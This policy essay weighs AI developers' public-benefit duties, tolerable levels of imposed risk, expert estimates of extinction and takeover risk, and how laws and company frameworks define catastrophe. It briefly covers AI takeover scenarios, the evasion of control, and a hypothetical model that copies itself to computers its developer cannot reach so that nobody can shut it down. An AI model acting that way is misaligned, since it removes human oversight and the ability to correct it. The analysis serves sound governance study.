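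AI is not to blame for most of this. In a speech reported in EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026), the Federal Reserve's Michael Barr said that labour's share of national income stayed between 60 and 65 per cent after the Second World War and began to fall in 2001, two decades before ChatGPT. Roytburg's *Workers’ share of America’s income is at a record low* (2026) cites the economist Gregory Daco, who thinks that even the recent productivity gains predate AI. Angelo's *Satya Nadella’s biggest AI bubble warning yet* (2026) describes a PwC survey in which 56 per cent of companies reported getting nothing out of AI.

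The figures do weaken the looser claim that whatever raises output will eventually benefit everyone. The US economy has grown over the past 25 years while workers' share of income has shrunk, so a developer that promises shared prosperity has to explain why AI would be different. Workers' pay can still rise as their share falls. If total income grew by 10 per cent while labour's share slipped from 54 to 53 per cent, workers as a group would be about 8 per cent better off. They can also gain as consumers, from cheaper or better services. But an average gain would do little for a translator who has lost most of her clients. To pass the third part, a developer would need evidence about the people who bear the losses, such as whether displaced workers found comparable jobs or whether a data centre's neighbours got the lower bills they were promised.

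### Public benefit in company law

Some developers have made public benefit part of their legal form. Anthropic and OpenAI's operating company are both public benefit corporations, a type of for-profit company under Delaware law. Such a company names a public benefit in its charter. Anthropic's is the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity. The directors must balance the named benefit, the stockholders' financial interests, and the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects.

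This allows directors to give up some profit for the public good but hardly forces them to. They meet the duty if they are well informed, have no personal stake in the decision, and do not choose something that no person of sound judgment would approve. At least every two years, the company must report to its stockholders on how it has promoted the benefit, using standards its own board has set. The law does not require the company to publish the report or let an outsider check it.

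Only stockholders who together own at least 2 per cent of the shares can sue to enforce the balancing duty. In a listed company, shares worth $2 million are enough if that is less. The statute expressly excludes any duty of directors to members of the public based on their interest in the benefit. Anthropic's board has to balance the interests of workers who lose their jobs to Claude, among others, but those workers cannot sue if it does so badly.

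Anthropic added a further safeguard, the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The company said in 2023 that the trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic and hold a special class of shares that lets them elect a growing number of directors, eventually a majority. This gives some power to people who do not profit from the company's growth. But the trustees choose their own successors, in consultation with Anthropic, so the public has no say in choosing them. A large enough supermajority of stockholders can also change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent.

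Anthropic's stock-market listing in November 2026 made the balancing duty easier to enforce. A listing does not end a company's status as a public benefit corporation or cancel a special class of shares, but it lets shareholders sue if they hold $2 million worth of shares, even if that is less than 2 per cent of the company. In a company worth a trillion dollars, 2 per cent would cost $20 billion, which only the largest investors could raise, whereas many pension funds and some rich individuals could buy $2 million worth. A campaign group with a wealthy backer could now bring a case, although it would still have to show that the board's decision was beyond what any sensible person would approve.

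The effect on the trust is harder to judge. If the supermajority rule Anthropic described in 2023 still applies, the people who could weaken the trust now include investors who bought their shares on an exchange and may care about little except the price. But these investors are more scattered than a handful of early backers, so a supermajority may be harder to assemble. We will learn more from the first real conflict between the trustees and investors concerned about the share price than from the documents.

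In OpenAI's case, public officials set some of the terms. OpenAI began as a charity, and state attorneys general supervise charities on the public's behalf, so when it restructured in October 2025 it needed the attorneys general of Delaware and California not to object. They agreed not to object, subject to conditions. The charity, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the business's directors and can remove them. On safety and security questions, those directors may consider only the mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, and not the stockholders' returns. The foundation's safety committee can order the company to halt a model's release. OpenAI must also notify the attorneys general of major changes to its governance.

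These terms go further than the ordinary law because they exclude profit from consideration in one class of decisions and give elected officials a reason to keep watching. But they don't require anyone to measure whether OpenAI's products benefit the public. The attorneys general could demand these terms because OpenAI had held its assets as a charity, so they could not have demanded the same of a developer that was a business from the start.

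### Benefits to some, risks to others

Americans seem to want both benefits and protection from AI, without trading one for the other. Just Capital's *The Public Wants to Believe in Corporate AI* describes a March 2026 survey in which 2,012 adults ranked their priorities for AI. They ranked preventing harm and manipulation, keeping humans in charge, and protecting personal data highest. Advances in health, education and engineering came below these but above worries about jobs and the environment. The sample was not random, so the exact order may not hold for the country as a whole.

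It makes sense to rank safety first because the fourth part of the test compares total benefits with total harms, and totals can hide who is harmed. Suppose a factory makes a medicine that saves a thousand lives a year, but its waste will probably kill five people in the village downstream. The benefits far outweigh the harms. The villagers could still object that nobody may kill them for other people's benefit, particularly if the factory could treat its waste and earn a little less. Paying them or giving them the medicine would not answer the objection unless they had agreed to the risk.

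AI developers are in a similar position when they weigh expected cures against a chance of catastrophe. The third part of the test helps with costs like a higher electricity bill, which a company can refund. It helps little with a risk of death, because people who die can't receive their share. Even if Amodei's company cured cancer, as he hopes AI will, it would not have permission to endanger everyone else just because patients were grateful.

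## How much risk may a developer impose on people who did not agree to it?

A rule against imposing any risk on anyone would make ordinary life impossible. Drivers slightly endanger every pedestrian they pass, and nobody expects them to ask first. But some risks are plainly too large for the benefit they bring. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, imagines a taxi driver who reaches a rising drawbridge and offers to jump it. Almost any passenger would refuse, because the jump would save only five minutes and would carry a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone in the car.

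A risk is acceptable when a specified group, using a specified procedure, has judged it worth bearing for the benefits that come with it. Regulators and scholars have argued for more than fifty years about which procedure is right, and the main candidates lead to different conclusions about which risks are acceptable.

### Four ways of setting a limit

*Revealed preference* means inferring what people accept from what they already do. In *Social benefit versus technological risk* (1969), the engineer Chauncey Starr argued that society had reached acceptable balances of benefit and harm by trial and error, so accident records would show what those balances were. He concluded that people accept risks about a thousand times greater in activities they choose, such as skiing, than in ones they do not choose, such as living near a power station. On that ratio, the risk an AI company may impose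 on a stranger is about a thousandth of the risk its engineers might willingly take themselves.

The method assumes that people knew the risks and could have avoided them, which was hardly true of the first generations of smokers. It also needs a record of past accidents, and nobody can find the acceptable chance of human extinction by trial and error.

Researchers measure *expressed preferences* by asking people which risks they find acceptable. In 1978 the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein had 76 members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic group, rate 30 activities and technologies for risk, benefit and acceptability. The participants thought most of the existing risks were too high, and saw little relation between an activity's risk and its benefit. This counts against Starr's assumption that society had already found the right balance. The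 participants would still tolerate more risk from more beneficial activities, though how much they tolerated also depended on how frightening and unfamiliar the hazard was. When other researchers repeated the exercise almost forty years later, the ranking of risks had hardly changed, but dread had become more important. People now particularly dreaded risks that were involuntary and uncontrollable, as an AI takeover would be.

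People's answers depend on the question, though, and people may not have settled views about dangers they have never considered. Cole and Withey (1981), in *Perspectives on Risk Perceptions*, doubted that anyone could identify a "socially acceptable" threshold of risk.

*Cost-benefit analysis* puts a money value on reducing risk and compares it with the cost. If each of a thousand people would pay £1,650 to remove a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying, together they would pay £1.65 million to prevent one death on average. The UK government's *Managing risks to the public* recommends the method for assessing how much society wants to spend on safety, and tells officials to involve the public as well. *Risk within reason* defends such calculations against intuition, arguing that society worries too much about rare but vivid dangers and about frontier technologies whose risks are hard to estimate, and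 too little about cars and diet. But because the method adds up gains and losses across everyone, it could justify the factory whose medicine saves a thousand lives and whose waste kills five villagers.

The *precautionary principle* puts more weight on avoiding the worst outcomes. In the version governments adopted at Rio de Janeiro in 1992, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. Stronger versions require whoever introduces a possible hazard to show first that it is safe. Häggström takes this view of AI and wants developers to show convincingly, before they release a model, that the risk is small. The usual objection is that inaction can be dangerous too. A strict precautionary rule could forbid a new vaccine because it might do harm, and also forbid withholding it.

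### The British limits

Britain's workplace regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), combines several of these methods. Its *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) sorts risks into three bands. Risks in the top band are intolerable in all but exceptional cases. Those in the bottom band are "broadly acceptable", and companies need to do little beyond following good practice. People tolerate risks in the middle band for their benefits, provided the company keeps them as low as reasonably practicable.

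The top band begins at a 1 in 1,000 chance of death a year for workers, and at 1 in 10,000 for members of the public who bear a risk "in the wider interest of society". The bottom band lies below 1 in a million for both groups. Like Starr, HSE is stricter about risks that people have not chosen, but by a factor of ten rather than Starr's thousand. HSE also says that the upper limits rarely decide whether a risk is accepted, because most industries keep risks well below them and public concern often rules out a hazard before it reaches them.

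The duty to keep risk as low as reasonably practicable has more effect on what a company must do. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, written for inspectors of major chemical sites and since withdrawn, reduces the duty to two questions: what more can the company do, and why has it not done it? The company must adopt a measure unless the cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Suppose a new valve would prevent a tenth of a death, on average, over its lifetime. At HSE's 2008 value of £1.65 million for a life, the benefit is £165,000. The guidance mentions a suggested upper limit of ten to one for the ratio of cost to benefit, so if the risk is close to the intolerable band, the company might have to fit the valve even if it cost £1.6 million.

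HSE has a separate criterion for accidents that kill many people at once. It regards an accident that kills 50 or more as intolerable if it is likely to happen more than once in 5,000 years. The figure comes from Canvey Island, on the Thames, where people lived close to several hazardous plants. Parliament discussed reports on the danger, and after improvements ministers judged the remaining risk to be just tolerable. HSE then applied that political decision to other places.

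HSE is stricter about developments that have not yet been built. It advises councils against most new housing near a chemical plant if residents would face more than a 1 in 100,000 chance of death a year, partly because refusing permission is much cheaper than making an existing site safer. HSE may also treat an activity as unacceptable when experts regard the safeguards as adequate but society has disagreed through democratic processes. One of its few examples is the ban on employing people under 18 in certain work with lead. The principle is close to a social licence, with a legislature or regulator interpreting the public's refusal.

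### One per cent over ten years

Suppose that AI development carries a 1 per cent chance of human extinction over the next ten years, spread evenly across them. Extinction would kill everyone, so each person's chance of dying from it would be about 1 in 1,000 a year.

| British standard | Risk of death per year | Equivalent over ten years | The example exceeds it by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit for workers | 1 in 1,000 | 1% | roughly equal |
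| Limit for the public | 1 in 10,000 | 0.1% | 10 times |
| Advice against new housing | 1 in 100,000 | 0.01% | 100 times |
| Broadly acceptable | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 1,000 times |

Everyone in the world would face the highest risk that HSE tolerates for workers, who chose their job and are paid for it. Developers would have to reduce the ten-year chance of extinction to 1 in 1,000 to meet HSE's limit for the public, and to 1 in 100,000 for the risk to be broadly acceptable.

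But these limits apply to each person's risk, however many people share it. This matters little for a chemical works with 300 close neighbours. If each of them faced the maximum risk for the public, one would die every 33 years on average. If eight billion people faced it, the average would be 800,000 deaths a year.

The criterion for large accidents does take numbers into account. To extend it beyond 50 deaths, HSE's guidance assumes that the tolerable frequency falls in proportion as the number of deaths rises. If *F* is the highest tolerable frequency per year of an accident that kills *N* people or more, then

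*F* = (1/5,000) × (50/*N*) = 0.01/*N*.

The limit for an accident that kills 100 people is once in 10,000 years, and for one that kills 10,000 people it is once in a million years. The limit falls in proportion to the number of deaths, so for eight billion deaths it is about 1 in 800 billion a year. The risk in the example, 1 in 1,000 a year, is 800 million times that limit.

That last figure is not a real limit, because HSE warns that its criterion applies directly only to major industrial sites and may not be valid even for a burst dam or a crush in a stadium. But the calculation does show how much the limit depends on which rule one extends. The individual and group limits differ by a factor of two for an accident that kills 50 neighbours, and by a factor of 80 million for one that kills everybody.

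Unlike an industrial accident, extinction would leave no survivors to learn from it and no later generations. Häggström calculates that a one in a million chance of killing everyone alive amounts to 8,000 expected lives lost, or 10 billion if a conservative estimate of the people who might otherwise live on Earth in the future is included. He is wary of both results, because multiplying tiny probabilities by enormous losses can justify almost anything. He thinks the danger to people already alive is reason enough to act. His doubt hardly affects the example, though, because a 1 per cent chance is not tiny.

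The duty to do whatever is reasonably practicable is easier to apply to AI than the limits are, because a developer can ask what more it could do without knowing the exact level of risk. If a precaution lowered the chance of extinction from 1 per cent to 0.9 per cent, it would prevent eight million deaths on average. At HSE's 2008 value for preventing a death, that is worth £13 trillion. By this reasoning, a developer would have to adopt almost any precaution that worked, including a long and costly delay, unless the delay itself led to deaths.

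### Can people consent to a shared risk?

The taxi passengers could refuse. Similarly, a doctor needs a patient's informed consent before a dangerous operation. Häggström considers extending this rule to AI and finds that it does not fit. He cites the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, who pointed out a dilemma for any project that affects many people. If everyone has a veto, almost no such project can go ahead, but without a veto people cannot opt out, and calling the arrangement informed consent is misleading.

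Häggström would settle for collective consent, given in elections where AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it. Häggström's later essay *Full speed ahead!* asks for the agreement of a solid majority of the world's population. Such agreement would be a far better basis for imposing the risk than a company's own judgement. But the minority who voted against would face the same danger as everyone else, and unlike residents near a planned pipeline, they could not move away.

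The first nuclear test, in July 1945, is a precedent for imposing a risk on people without asking them. Before the test, physicists on the Manhattan Project considered whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. Three of them concluded that this was very unlikely, though they wrote in their report that further work was "highly desirable". The explosion could not in fact have ignited the atmosphere, but the people who set off the bomb did not know that for certain.

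When actual consent is impossible, philosophers often ask what people *would* agree to, as Kant did with laws. Hansson has proposed a test of this kind, in which everyone has a right not to be exposed to risk by others, but the right is overridden if the exposure is part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. Road traffic comes reasonably close to such a system. A cyclist faces danger from a baker's van, the baker faces danger from other people's vans, and both get bread and medicine delivered.

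AI development does much worse on this test. A fisherman in Senegal imposes no comparable risk on a company in San Francisco, and he has little say over the rules. The exchange would be fairer if AI brought good medical care to his town, but if the company could have provided the same care more safely, part of the risk he bears would still bring him no benefit.

Contractualists approach the question through people's objections. T. M. Scanlon holds that an act is wrong if every principle permitting it is one that somebody could reasonably reject. Each person's objection counts separately, so many small gains to others cannot outweigh one person's grave loss. With risk, it matters a good deal whether people object before or after they know the outcome. For example, a vaccine might reduce every child's chance of dying from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000, but itself cause the remaining deaths. Every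 child has better prospects with the vaccine, yet the parents of a child it killed would have a very strong objection afterwards. Johann Frick defends judging such policies by each person's prospects beforehand, which would allow the vaccine.

On Frick's contractualist approach, a developer could impose some risk of extinction if everyone's prospects were better with the technology than without it. This condition is hard to meet, because an 80-year-old with heart disease might reasonably accept a 5 per cent risk for the chance of a cure, while a healthy 20-year-old might reasonably object. The developer's staff would die too, which matters because they would not be sacrificing a few others for their own gain, but they also stand to receive a far larger share of the rewards. Contractualism is less helpful about future generations. People who will never exist cannot object to anything, so it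 may understate how bad extinction would be.

Compensation can make some imposed risks fairer, as when an airport pays for its neighbours' double glazing. After extinction there would be nobody to pay, so a developer would have to pay people in advance for bearing the risk. Using the value HSE places on preventing a death, compensation for a 1 in 1,000 annual chance of death would be £1,650 a year for each person, or £13 trillion a year for the world, many times what the AI industry earns. Even if someone found the money, anyone who had refused to accept the risk in return for payment would still be exposed to it.

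### The case that delay costs lives

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, disputes the assumption in all these arguments that a world without more advanced AI is the safe option. About 170,000 people die every day of disease, ageing and other causes, and everyone now alive is on course to die too. Superintelligence might cure most diseases and reverse ageing. Bostrom therefore compares building it to risky surgery for a fatal condition and rejects the more common comparison with Russian roulette.

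About 62 million people die of ordinary causes each year. The extinction risk in the example, 1 in 1,000 a year, amounts to eight million expected deaths a year. If advanced AI prevented one ordinary death in seven, it would save more people on average than it killed. Someone who applies the British limits to AI and ignores ordinary deaths is counting the deaths AI might cause but not those it might prevent.

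Bostrom's simplest model goes much further. He assumes that people have 40 years left to live on average, and that superintelligence would keep everyone's risk of death as low as that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If launching it carries a chance *x* of killing everyone at once, launching lengthens the average life when

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

that is, when *x* is below 97 per cent. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the same reasoning would still tolerate a 33 per cent risk.

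Developers need not choose between launching now and never launching, so Bostrom also asks how long it is worth waiting while researchers make the technology safer. In the basic version of this model, one person in forty dies during each year of waiting, and waiting makes sense only while safety work reduces the risk by enough to make up for those deaths. If safety work removes 10 per cent of the remaining risk each year, the best wait is about nine years when the risk starts at 50 per cent, about eight months when it starts at 20 per cent, and zero when it starts at 10 per cent. In each case, it is best to launch once the risk is below about 19 per cent. Discounting the distant future, or assuming that people are reluctant to gamble with the years they already have, lengthens the delays but rarely makes them very long.

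Bostrom also argues that a policy that gives priority to the worst off would move faster, because old, sick and very poor people have the least to lose and the least time to wait. On his account, a comfortable 30-year-old who calls for twenty years of caution is asking people of 75 to give up their only chance of benefiting. He adds that a pause could fail, for example by coming too early and discrediting later warnings, shifting the work to less careful or military developers, or becoming permanent.

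His advice is to be "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that developers should move quickly to build a system capable of superintelligence, then be ready to pause before using it widely. A delay at that stage should gain the most safety, because developers can then study the real system. Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* had already found in 2021 that a large risk can be worth taking. It concluded that a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and that selfish people who valued their own survival should gamble even more.

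### Replies to the argument from delay

Bostrom's result depends partly on the assumption that one person in forty dies each year. That would mean about 200 million deaths a year, three times the number implied by his own daily figure. Many people have decades left to live and are unlikely to die during a short pause. With the actual death rate in the formula, the highest risk at which launching is better than waiting falls from about 19 per cent to about 6 per cent. That is still a high risk, but the argument for hurrying is much weaker.

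Delaying superintelligence by one year would lead to at most about 62 million additional deaths, even if it would have ended death the day it arrived. Reducing the chance of extinction by one percentage point would save 80 million lives on average. A year's delay therefore benefits people alive today on average if it reduces the risk by at least 0.8 of a percentage point. Safety researchers might not achieve that, particularly in a pause that came too early, but it is a fairly low threshold.

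Bostrom acknowledges that his model in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* counts only people who are already alive, and he leaves the interests of possible future generations for later work. Häggström finds this unsatisfactory in a paper that policymakers may use, and thinks most people care about more than their own lifespan. He suspects that few people would accept a 20 per cent, or even a 1 per cent, chance of dying in an AI catastrophe for the prospect of living to 1,000. In an online discussion of the paper, a reader objected that ordinary people also want the world not to end. Someone replied that people do have such preferences, but defended the paper as a study of one part of a complicated ethical question. Another reply was that governments make decisions on an even narrower basis, since voters care little about people born thousands of years from now, or even about foreigners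 alive today. That is probably true of many voters, but it does not justify this fault in existing policy.

The comparison with surgery also counts against the developer. A surgeon who is certain that an operation would lengthen a patient's life must still ask for consent, and may not operate if a competent patient refuses. Häggström complains that Bostrom never mentions consent. People would also disagree about whether to accept the risk from AI, as Bostrom's remarks about age and poverty imply, and a developer cannot limit that risk to those who are willing to take it.

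The argument from delay is therefore a sound objection to a limit on risk that ignores the benefits of AI altogether. Governments have good reason to count the deaths that caution would cause and to look for the kind of delay that gains the most safety, but this does not entitle a company to make the choice for everyone.

### What do experts think the risk is?

In a 2023 survey, 1,321 AI researchers estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives their median answer as 5 per cent and their mean as 16.2 per cent. The mean is higher because a minority gave very large figures. Scher and colleagues report that 38 per cent of respondents saw at least a 10 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome if AI came to outperform humans at every task.

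Well-known individuals disagree even more. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists estimates from below 0.01 per cent, by the AI pioneer Yann LeCun, to 99.9 per cent, by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. Anthropic's Dario Amodei estimates 10 to 25 per cent, Yoshua Bengio 20 per cent, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and prominent writer on the dangers of AI, above 95 per cent. These figures are hard to compare because some people mean extinction, others mean a permanent loss of control, and their time periods differ. Forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus give lower estimates than most people on the list. According to *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), in March 2026 they put the chance of human extinction or near-extinction by 2100 at 5 per cent, and AI accounted for about three of those five percentage points.

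Some of the disagreement may come from unequal knowledge. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that the researchers who knew least about the basic ideas of AI safety were the least concerned. But people who already fear a catastrophe are more likely to read about how to prevent one, so the fear may have come before the knowledge.

Paul Christiano's risk estimates carry unusual weight because he helped invent the technique of training AI models on human feedback and, in September 2026, joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation and its safety committee. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control at 4 per cent over the next year and 15 per cent over three years. He called these numbers a way of stating his beliefs and said he had no model that could produce precise or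 stable estimates. He also wrote that the industry was not on track to reduce the risk to "an acceptable level", but gave no figure for that level.

Christiano's estimate of the risk of an AI takeover had risen by November. Wells (2026), in *Driverless*, reports a Toronto lecture in which he described a takeover as AI systems being in charge of what happens on Earth, with humans no more able to stop them than a private citizen could stop the US military. He called the risk within three years high, and thought it would be "something like a coin flip" if companies developed AI as fast as they could. He told Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, that the risk over the next year was "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk". Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, notes that he was speaking as a private citizen, and that a month of AI results in mathematics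 had helped change his mind.

A takeover would not necessarily kill everyone, though Christiano thinks it reasonably likely that many people would die. If it did kill everyone, a 10 per cent risk in one year would be a thousand times the British limit on risk to the public. His estimate more than doubled in ten weeks, which is some reason both to worry and to avoid relying on the exact number.

### How much risk would people accept?

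People's estimates of how likely a catastrophe is do not show how much risk they would accept. Someone who expects a 5 per cent chance of disaster may consider that risk far too high or well worth taking. Surveys mostly measure how likely people think a catastrophe is. At a public event at Harvard, for example, the audience's median estimate before the discussion was between 40 and 60 per cent, far above the researchers' 5 per cent. People who go to an event about existential risk are not typical, and their estimates do not show how much risk they would tolerate.

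The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has answered the second question for himself. Häggström recounts that in 2023 Aaronson proposed that everyone has a "Faust parameter", the highest chance of extinction they would accept in exchange for continued AI development, and gave his own as 2 per cent. Aaronson reasoned that AI might save humanity from other threats it faces. Häggström does not give his own figure, but says it is far below the present risk, which he puts at more than 10 per cent.

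The closest evidence on the wider public's views is the Future of Life Institute's poll on superintelligence, in which most respondents wanted developers to wait until scientists agreed that it was safe. This suggests a low tolerance for risk, but the question did not include any probability, or any cures that people might have to wait for. A better survey would describe a benefit, such as a treatment for dementia ten years sooner, and have respondents give the highest chance of catastrophe they would accept in return. Many people would struggle with the difference between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000, so researchers would have to check that respondents understood the figures.

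Aaronson's 2 per cent applies to AI development as a whole, and Häggström warns against applying it to each new model. If every release carried a 2 per cent risk, humanity would probably be extinct after 35 releases. A limit for each company would fail for the same reason. If AI may expose the world to a risk of at most 1 in 10,000 a year, and five companies are building equally dangerous systems, each may contribute only 1 in 50,000.

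### Setting a limit on a risk that nobody can measure

Suppose a legislature adopted the British limit for the public and allowed at most a 0.1 per cent chance of extinction from AI over ten years. LeCun could say that the industry's risk is already a tenth of that limit, and Yudkowsky that it is more than 900 times the limit. Neither could prove the other wrong with a record of past accidents, as engineers can for a valve or an aircraft engine.

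A legislator who does not know whom to believe has to allow for both possibilities. If she thinks it 99 per cent likely that LeCun is right and 1 per cent likely that Yudkowsky is, her own estimate of the risk is

0.99 × 0.01% + 0.01 × 95% ≈ 1%,

ten times the limit. To conclude that the industry complies, she would have to be 99.9 per cent sure that Yudkowsky is mistaken. This way of reasoning could be abused, because anyone might block a new technology by announcing a frightening number, so she should give weight to an estimate only if there are good reasons behind it. But Yudkowsky is far from alone, and even the median researcher's 5 per cent is fifty times the limit.

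Disagreement among experts therefore matters far less under a strict limit than under a lax one. Only experts who are very confident that AI is safe could think the industry meets a strict limit. With a laxer limit of 10 per cent, about half of the people on the list of well-known estimates could say that developers comply and half that they do not. Whoever chose the estimator would in effect decide whether development could continue, and a developer that assesses its own models has an obvious reason to choose an optimist.

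Häggström's rule on the burden of proof deals with part of this problem. Under such a rule, a developer that cannot show its risk is below the limit has not met the limit, even if LeCun turns out to be right. The people who did not agree to the risk no longer have to prove that it is real before they are protected from it. However, the rule would also delay some safe and useful systems, and some people would die waiting for them.

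## Who decides what counts as a catastrophe?

A legislature that wanted to limit the chance of an AI catastrophe would first have to define one. California sets the threshold at more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI's main safety framework, sets the threshold for "severe harm" at thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. An attack that killed 60 people would be a catastrophe under California's definition but fall far short of OpenAI's threshold.

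### From promises to laws

At first, AI developers set the thresholds for catastrophic risk themselves. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft, signed the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments*. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework would state at what point a model's severe risks became intolerable, and the company would not develop or release a model if it could not keep the risks below that point. Governments could give their views on where each company set its thresholds.

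Most of the leading American developers published a framework by the deadline or soon after, though several other signatories did not. The promise to hold back a dangerous model depended on the companies' goodwill, and in February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally. Governments at Seoul had also hoped to work out shared thresholds in time for the Paris summit, but it produced none.

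The promise to publish lasted better because legislators made it a legal duty. According to CalMatters, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) requires large frontier developers to write a framework, follow it and publish it on their websites. New York's RAISE Act will impose much the same duty. The governor signed it in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026, and according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The European Union has a code of practice, and independent experts drafted its safety chapter for the European Commission. On the website EU Artificial Intelligence Act, the chairs describe the code as a voluntary way for developers to comply with the EU's AI Act.

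The American threshold fell during the legislative process. It was 100 people in a California State Assembly analysis of an earlier draft of SB 53, and 50 in the Assembly's analysis of the final bill. New York also started at 100, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) records, and then adopted California's definition. It is hard to think of a discovery about AI that would make 50 deaths a better threshold than 100. The legislators were bargaining over this number and other terms. Andrews, in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, reports that New York's governor reduced what the bill required of developers after pressure from the technology industry.

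### Six definitions compared

The two state laws, the EU code and the policies of three leading developers differ in much more than the number of deaths. (Anthropic calls its framework the *Responsible Scaling Policy*, and Google DeepMind's is the *Frontier Safety Framework*.)

| Text | Amount of harm | Causes that count | Who judges | What the developer publishes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | More than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in property damage, in one incident | Expert-level help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; cyberattacks or serious crimes by a model without meaningful human oversight; a model evading control | The developer, under its own framework | Its framework, and a report on each new model with a summary of the risk assessment |
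| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Same as California | Same as California | The developer, with a new state office overseeing the law | Same as California |
| EU code of practice | No number; large-scale effects on health, safety, security, rights or society | The same kinds of weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, harmful manipulation, and other risks the developer identifies | The developer, which reports to the EU's AI Office | Summaries, where the public needs them to assess or reduce the risk |
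| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | Thousands dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI that improves itself | OpenAI's leadership, on the advice of an internal group and under a board committee | Test results and reasons for major releases, with possible redactions |
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy | Thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars, as an example in the 2023 version | Chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI systems, automated research | Anthropic's leadership | The policy and regular risk reports, with possible redactions |
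| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework | "Severe" harm, with no number | Weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, automated AI research, AI that undermines human control | Google | The framework and summaries of test results |

California's law counts serious injuries as well as deaths towards its threshold of 50, though people often quote only the deaths. The text is reproduced in Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 53* (2025). A gas attack that blinded 200 people and killed nobody would therefore count. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote in 2026 to comply with the Californian and European rules, uses "greater than 50 fatalities". OpenAI gives this as one example of severe harm, so it may not mean to exclude injuries, but anyone who read only the company's version would get a narrower idea of the law.

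Whether a harm counts as a catastrophe can depend more on its cause than on its size. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) lists three exclusions from the definition in California's SB 53: risks from information that was already publicly accessible, lawful activity by the federal government, and harm to which the model did not materially contribute. If the armed forces lawfully used a model in an operation that killed thousands, the deaths would not count as a catastrophe under the law.

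The financial thresholds are also high relative to the death thresholds. A billion dollars for 50 deaths is $20 million per death, and OpenAI's figures imply roughly $100 million, far above the £1.65 million that Britain's HSE used. Although nobody intended these thresholds as prices for lives, they can exclude an economic disaster that ruins tens of thousands of families.

The EU code has no such figures because the AI Act has none. In the Act's definition, quoted by Emergo by UL, a consultancy for medical device makers, a systemic risk is specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models and has a significant impact on the EU market, because of either the models' reach or their effects on public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. This is by far the broadest of the six definitions. But the code leaves developers to decide how much of this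 risk is acceptable. Under its fourth commitment, as the EU Artificial Intelligence Act website gives it, developers set their own criteria, judge whether the model meets them, and decide on that basis whether to go ahead.

### Three cases

Consider three things that might go wrong.

In the first, a model gives expert help to a man who makes a poison and kills 60 people at a railway station.

In the second case, a chatbot with 50 million users is a little too reassuring about chest pain, so some of them see a doctor too late. If this raises each user's chance of dying by 1 in 10,000 a year, 5,000 more people die each year, and no one can tell which deaths the chatbot caused.

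In the third, a model copies itself to computers that its developer cannot reach, and nobody can shut it down. It has not hurt anyone so far.

| Does it count? | 60 deaths in one attack | Slow harm to millions | Loss of control, no deaths yet |
|---|---|---|---|
| California and New York | Yes | No | Only if it could foreseeably lead to harm on the required scale |
| EU code | Probably | Arguably | Yes |
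| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | No | No | Not by itself |
| Anthropic | Below its 2023 example | Probably not | Probably |
| Google DeepMind | Unclear | Only if the model manipulates people | Probably |

The poisoning counts as a catastrophe in California because of both the number of deaths and how the man used the model. If the same number of patients, 60, had died because a hospital's software, built on the same model, recommended the wrong doses, their deaths would probably not legally count as a catastrophe. Nobody would have made a weapon, doctors would have been supervising, and the model would not have evaded anyone's control.

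OpenAI's framework might still have helped to prevent the poisoning, even though the attack is too small to meet the company's definition of "severe harm". OpenAI requires safeguards before it releases any model that can meaningfully help a novice make a known chemical weapon, and it would not know in advance whether such a weapon would kill 60 people or 6,000. The definitions mostly determine which dangers a developer prepares for, and preparation against a large attack will often work against a smaller one.

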